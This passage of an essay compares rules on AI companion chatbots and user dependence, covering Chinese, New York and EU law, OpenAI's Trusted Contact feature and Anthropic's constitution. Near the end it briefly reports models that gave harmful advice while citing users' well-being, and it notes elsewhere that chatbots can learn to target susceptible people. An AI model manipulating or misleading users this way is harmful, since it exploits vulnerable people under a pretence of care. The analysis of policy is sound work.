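China's first proposal, draft rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025), required providers to be able to recognise users' states and to assess their emotions and their dependence on the product. Providers had to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the duty to assess users applied only "so long as user privacy is protected".

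The final rules, in force since 15 July 2026, drop this general duty to assess emotions and dependence. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* translates them into English. The rules apply to services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as companion apps, but not to ordinary customer service or work assistants. Providers must still promptly identify risks to users' safety and respond as the rules specify.

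| What the provider finds | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Extreme emotions | Comfort the user and encourage them to seek help |
| Signs of overdependence or addiction | Remind the user conspicuously that an AI generates the replies |
| Major financial loss, or a clear intention to commit suicide or self-harm | Intervene, and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |
| More than two hours of continuous use | Remind the user to watch the time |

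A provider could not easily avoid these duties by choosing not to monitor users. The rules require it to be able to warn about overdependence, and its safety assessments must cover how it identifies users in extreme situations. Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, describes the rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress. Providers therefore need some monitoring, but the text does not require a running score of every user's dependence, and the two-hour reminder requires only a timer.

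If the provider noticed signs of dependence in the divorced man, it would have to show him a reminder even though he had asked the chatbot to avoid the subject, but it would not have to tell his family. If he said he intended to kill himself, it would have to contact someone, and the rules do not require his agreement at the time. Providers must ask users for information such as an emergency contact at registration.

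The Chinese rules also limit what a system may optimise. Providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A separate article forbids catering to users so excessively that it makes them dependent and harms their real relationships. That article could apply to a company whose chatbot learned to maximise return visits, even if the company never intended to make anyone dependent.

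In other respects, the final version requires less of companies than the draft did. The draft required a person to take over the conversation when a user talked explicitly about suicide, and the final rules do not. The draft also barred companies from training models on any conversation with a user without separate consent, while the final version protects only sensitive personal information. Fines for serious violations range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum, for harm to life or health, at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. That is little for a large company, so an order to stop offering the service would probably be the greater threat.

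*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares China's draft with laws in New York and California. Xin says the American laws let users decide how close to get to a chatbot and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, largely fits that description. Operators must have a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must refer those users to crisis services. They must also remind users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours in a long one, that they are not talking to a human. The law does not require operators to estimate users' dependence or contact a relative.

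The EU AI Act limits how companies may exploit users' distress or dependence, but it does not require chatbots to look for either. It bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether or not a system was designed to have this effect, which matters because chatbots trained on users' ratings can learn to single out susceptible people without anyone intending it. A separate ban protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability, or social or economic situation. Loneliness is not on that list, so a lonely adult with none of those vulnerabilities would have to rely on the ban on manipulation.

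| Law | What companies must detect | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| EU vehicle rules | Drowsiness and distraction | Sharing the data, or keeping it after processing |
| EU AI Act | None of these states | Most emotion recognition at work and in education, and harmful manipulation |
| China's rules | Safety risks, including suicidal intent | Making dependence or psychological control a goal |
| New York's companion law | Expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Offering a companion without a protocol for these |

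### Whether doing nothing is neutral

People who favour intervention can reply that the chatbot influences the man whatever it does. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler make a similar argument about "nudges", which change how a choice is presented without removing any option. In the encyclopedia's summary, any arrangement of options makes people more likely to choose some than others, so someone has to decide on the arrangement. A school cafeteria, for example, has to put some food at eye level.

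The same is true of a companion app. Its designers have to decide whether it ends each reply with a question and whether it messages the man the next morning. If those decisions help keep him talking for five hours a night, the company cannot claim that it left him alone.

This reply shows that the company is responsible for its defaults, but not that it has to track anyone. It could drop the morning message for every user without estimating who is dependent. Setting a default also differs from overriding a refusal. Until the man says something, the company chooses whether the chatbot stays silent or reminds him of the time, but once he has asked it to drop the subject, silence is his own choice.

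The reply is more convincing when the company already has evidence of danger. If its software has flagged a message about suicide, ignoring the flag is a decision about that user. A company could avoid such decisions by not monitoring conversations. That would protect the privacy of millions of people, but some users in danger would get no help.

Even a justified intervention can use the wrong means. According to the encyclopedia, defenders of nudging reject methods such as subliminal messages because these are not transparent and would stop working if anyone openly advocated them. A visible reminder of the time meets this standard, but the deliberately duller answers do not.

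### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

OpenAI looks for signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same figure for users who showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Futurism later reported that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, and 0.15% of them would be 1.35 million people.

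OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults. A user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact. Trained staff then review the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason and encourages them to check in. The message includes none of the user's conversation with ChatGPT.

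This design meets the third premise because the user has actually agreed. It also uses a milder intervention than a call to the emergency services, so a mistake does less harm. However, the user can remove the contact at any time, including during a crisis, so the feature does not firmly commit people to a decision they made when they were well.

OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not reflect what the user is experiencing, but it published no rates of false or missed alerts with the announcement. In October 2025, it had reported that a new version of GPT-5 responded as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. Those figures measure the quality of ChatGPT's replies, not how accurately the monitoring finds people in danger.

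The hypothetical detector shows why the missing figures matter. If it screened 900 million people in a week, it would produce about 9.8 million alerts. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 20,000 full-time staff. OpenAI says that a small team reviews the cases, so either its detector must flag a much smaller share of users or the team must review only the few users who have chosen a contact. A stricter detector would produce fewer false alerts but probably miss more people.

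The feature also helps only people who sign up for it. Futurism points out that some people tell ChatGPT about their troubles because they do not want another person to know, and asks what OpenAI does when a user who has named no contact shows signs of crisis. OpenAI says ChatGPT will still direct people to crisis lines or emergency services when appropriate, whether or not they have named a contact.

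Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should think and behave. Under it, Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Claude should not encourage people to rely on it more than is good for them, judged by whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve her skills probably does. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

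The constitution lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk. Claude would generally respect such a request from the divorced man, but could suggest help again if he began to talk about suicide. Claude has to judge his state to follow this rule, although the constitution does not ask for a separate numerical estimate.

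The test of what a user would endorse on reflection is much like the hypothetical half of the third premise. It has the same weakness, because the system has to judge what he would endorse and may be wrong or biased. For example, the models that Williams and colleagues trained usually justified harmful advice by citing the user's well-being. A companion chatbot could reduce this risk by asking each new user whether it should speak up if he starts spending hours a night with it. It would then have his actual agreement or refusal, and it could ask again after a few months in case he had changed his mind.
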